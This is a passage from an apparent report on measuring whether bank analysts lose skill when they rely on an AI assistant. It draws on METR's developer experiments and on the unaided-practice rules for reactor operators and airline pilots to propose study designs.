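The unaided tests only work if people agree to work without AI. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, found that this can no longer be safely assumed. In its first experiment, with data from February to June 2025, METR randomly assigned software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI, and tasks took 19% longer with AI. In August 2025 it began a larger experiment, which eventually covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. This time, more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI.

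The developers who took part chose which tasks to submit, and 30–50% said they held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. Some were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do unaided, and one finished none of them. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made these problems worse.

Developers who had also been in the first experiment now took an estimated 18% less time on tasks with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less. METR considers these results very weak evidence about the size of the speedup. It thinks the true effect is probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those AI helped most. It is considering six other approaches, including shorter, more intensive experiments with better pay, fixed tasks that everyone has to do, and assigning each developer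 to work either always or never with AI.

METR measured speed rather than loss of skill, but the bank could run into the same difficulties. The analysts who most dislike working without the assistant may be those who have lost the most skill. If they skip the unaided tests, the average score will be too high. The bank can avoid some of these problems by choosing the cases itself, holding the tests in paid working hours and keeping them short. It should also count refusals in each team. If 2% of analysts refuse the baseline test and 20% refuse two years later, that rise is a finding in itself, though it could mean either that they feel less capable or that they are impatient with slower work.

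If a fifth of the analysts leave each year, only about 20 of the original 40 remain after three years, which makes a small loss of skill harder to detect. The bank should give everyone who resigns a final test without AI, to find out whether the people who left had declined faster than those who stayed. It should track their replacements as a separate group, because new recruits can show a failure to learn the skill (never-skilling) but not the loss of it (deskilling).

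Even if nobody sees the same item twice, analysts learn what the tests are like, partly by talking to each other. They may learn that half the items contain a hidden owner and become more suspicious than they are at work. Varying the share of bad files helps, and d′ is less sensitive to such changes in suspicion than a simple score. Planted errors in daily work are harder to prepare for, which is one reason to use both them and the tests.

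Withholding a useful tool raises an ethical problem, because teams without the assistant may overlook sanctioned owners it would have found. A staggered rollout makes this easier to justify while nobody knows whether the tool does more good than harm, and many employers could not train everyone at once anyway. Drawing lots is also a fair way to decide who waits. But the bank should agree in advance on when it would stop. If the first teams miss half as many sanctioned owners as the others, it would be hard to defend making teams 7 and 8 wait another year to measure skill loss more precisely. Conversely, a large increase in accepted errors should halt the rollout.

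### What reactor operators and pilots already have to do

Some professions have had regular practice and unaided tests for decades, though these may sound like an extravagant demand on a bank. The US rules in eCFR's *Licenses* require operators of nuclear power reactors to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts every calendar quarter. Anyone who falls short must work 40 hours under supervision, including a complete tour of the plant, before returning to the job.

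Operators must also pass an operating test every year and a written examination as part of a retraining programme that lasts at most two years. They practise some rare emergencies, such as a loss of coolant, every year and others, such as a stuck control rod, every two years. They can practise on a simulator if it closely resembles their own plant. The plant must keep the examinations, answers and results until the operator's licence is due for renewal. These records are very well suited to studying skill over a career, and most employers of analysts have nothing like them.

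eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires US airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings within the past 90 days, in the type of aircraft they fly or a suitable simulator. A pilot who has not must make three under supervision, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. The rule does not specify how much of the flying a pilot must do by hand.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airlines, relies largely on encouragement to keep pilots flying by hand. In January 2013 it urged airlines to give pilots more opportunities to do so. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) found that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had followed this advice and had no way to find out how often pilots flew manually. The report gives an estimate that automation was in use for 90% of flying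 time. Checking the automation also received little attention, since only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that auditors reviewed specifically mentioned the pilot's job of monitoring the aircraft. A bank that only encourages analysts to do some files without AI probably wouldn't know how often they did so either.

The FAA's newer, non-binding advice, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that pilots occasionally fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, and perhaps entire flights. It also warns that many required hand-flying exercises are so familiar that they may not show a pilot's real skill, and suggests adding unexpected situations. A yearly test for analysts could have the same problem if it always hides the owner behind a holding company in the same few countries.

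The FAA advises airlines against quotas such as ten hours of manual flying a month unless scientific evidence supports them. This is a fair objection to any fixed number, including reactor operators' seven shifts a quarter, which may be more or less than they need. Gan and Gan would keep the structure of the reactor rules, with a minimum amount of unaided checking, periodic tests and a supervised return for people who fall below the minimum. But they would base that minimum on the share of errors people have to detect rather than on hours.

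Nobody knows yet what the minimum is for analysts. Gan and Gan suggest a separate randomised trial of training within the main study, which could establish it. The bank could have half of the analysts complete two files a month without the assistant and the other half eight. If both groups keep the same d′, two files are probably enough. But with only 20 analysts in each half, the bank might need three years to notice that the first group was losing 15% of its skill a year and the second group none.
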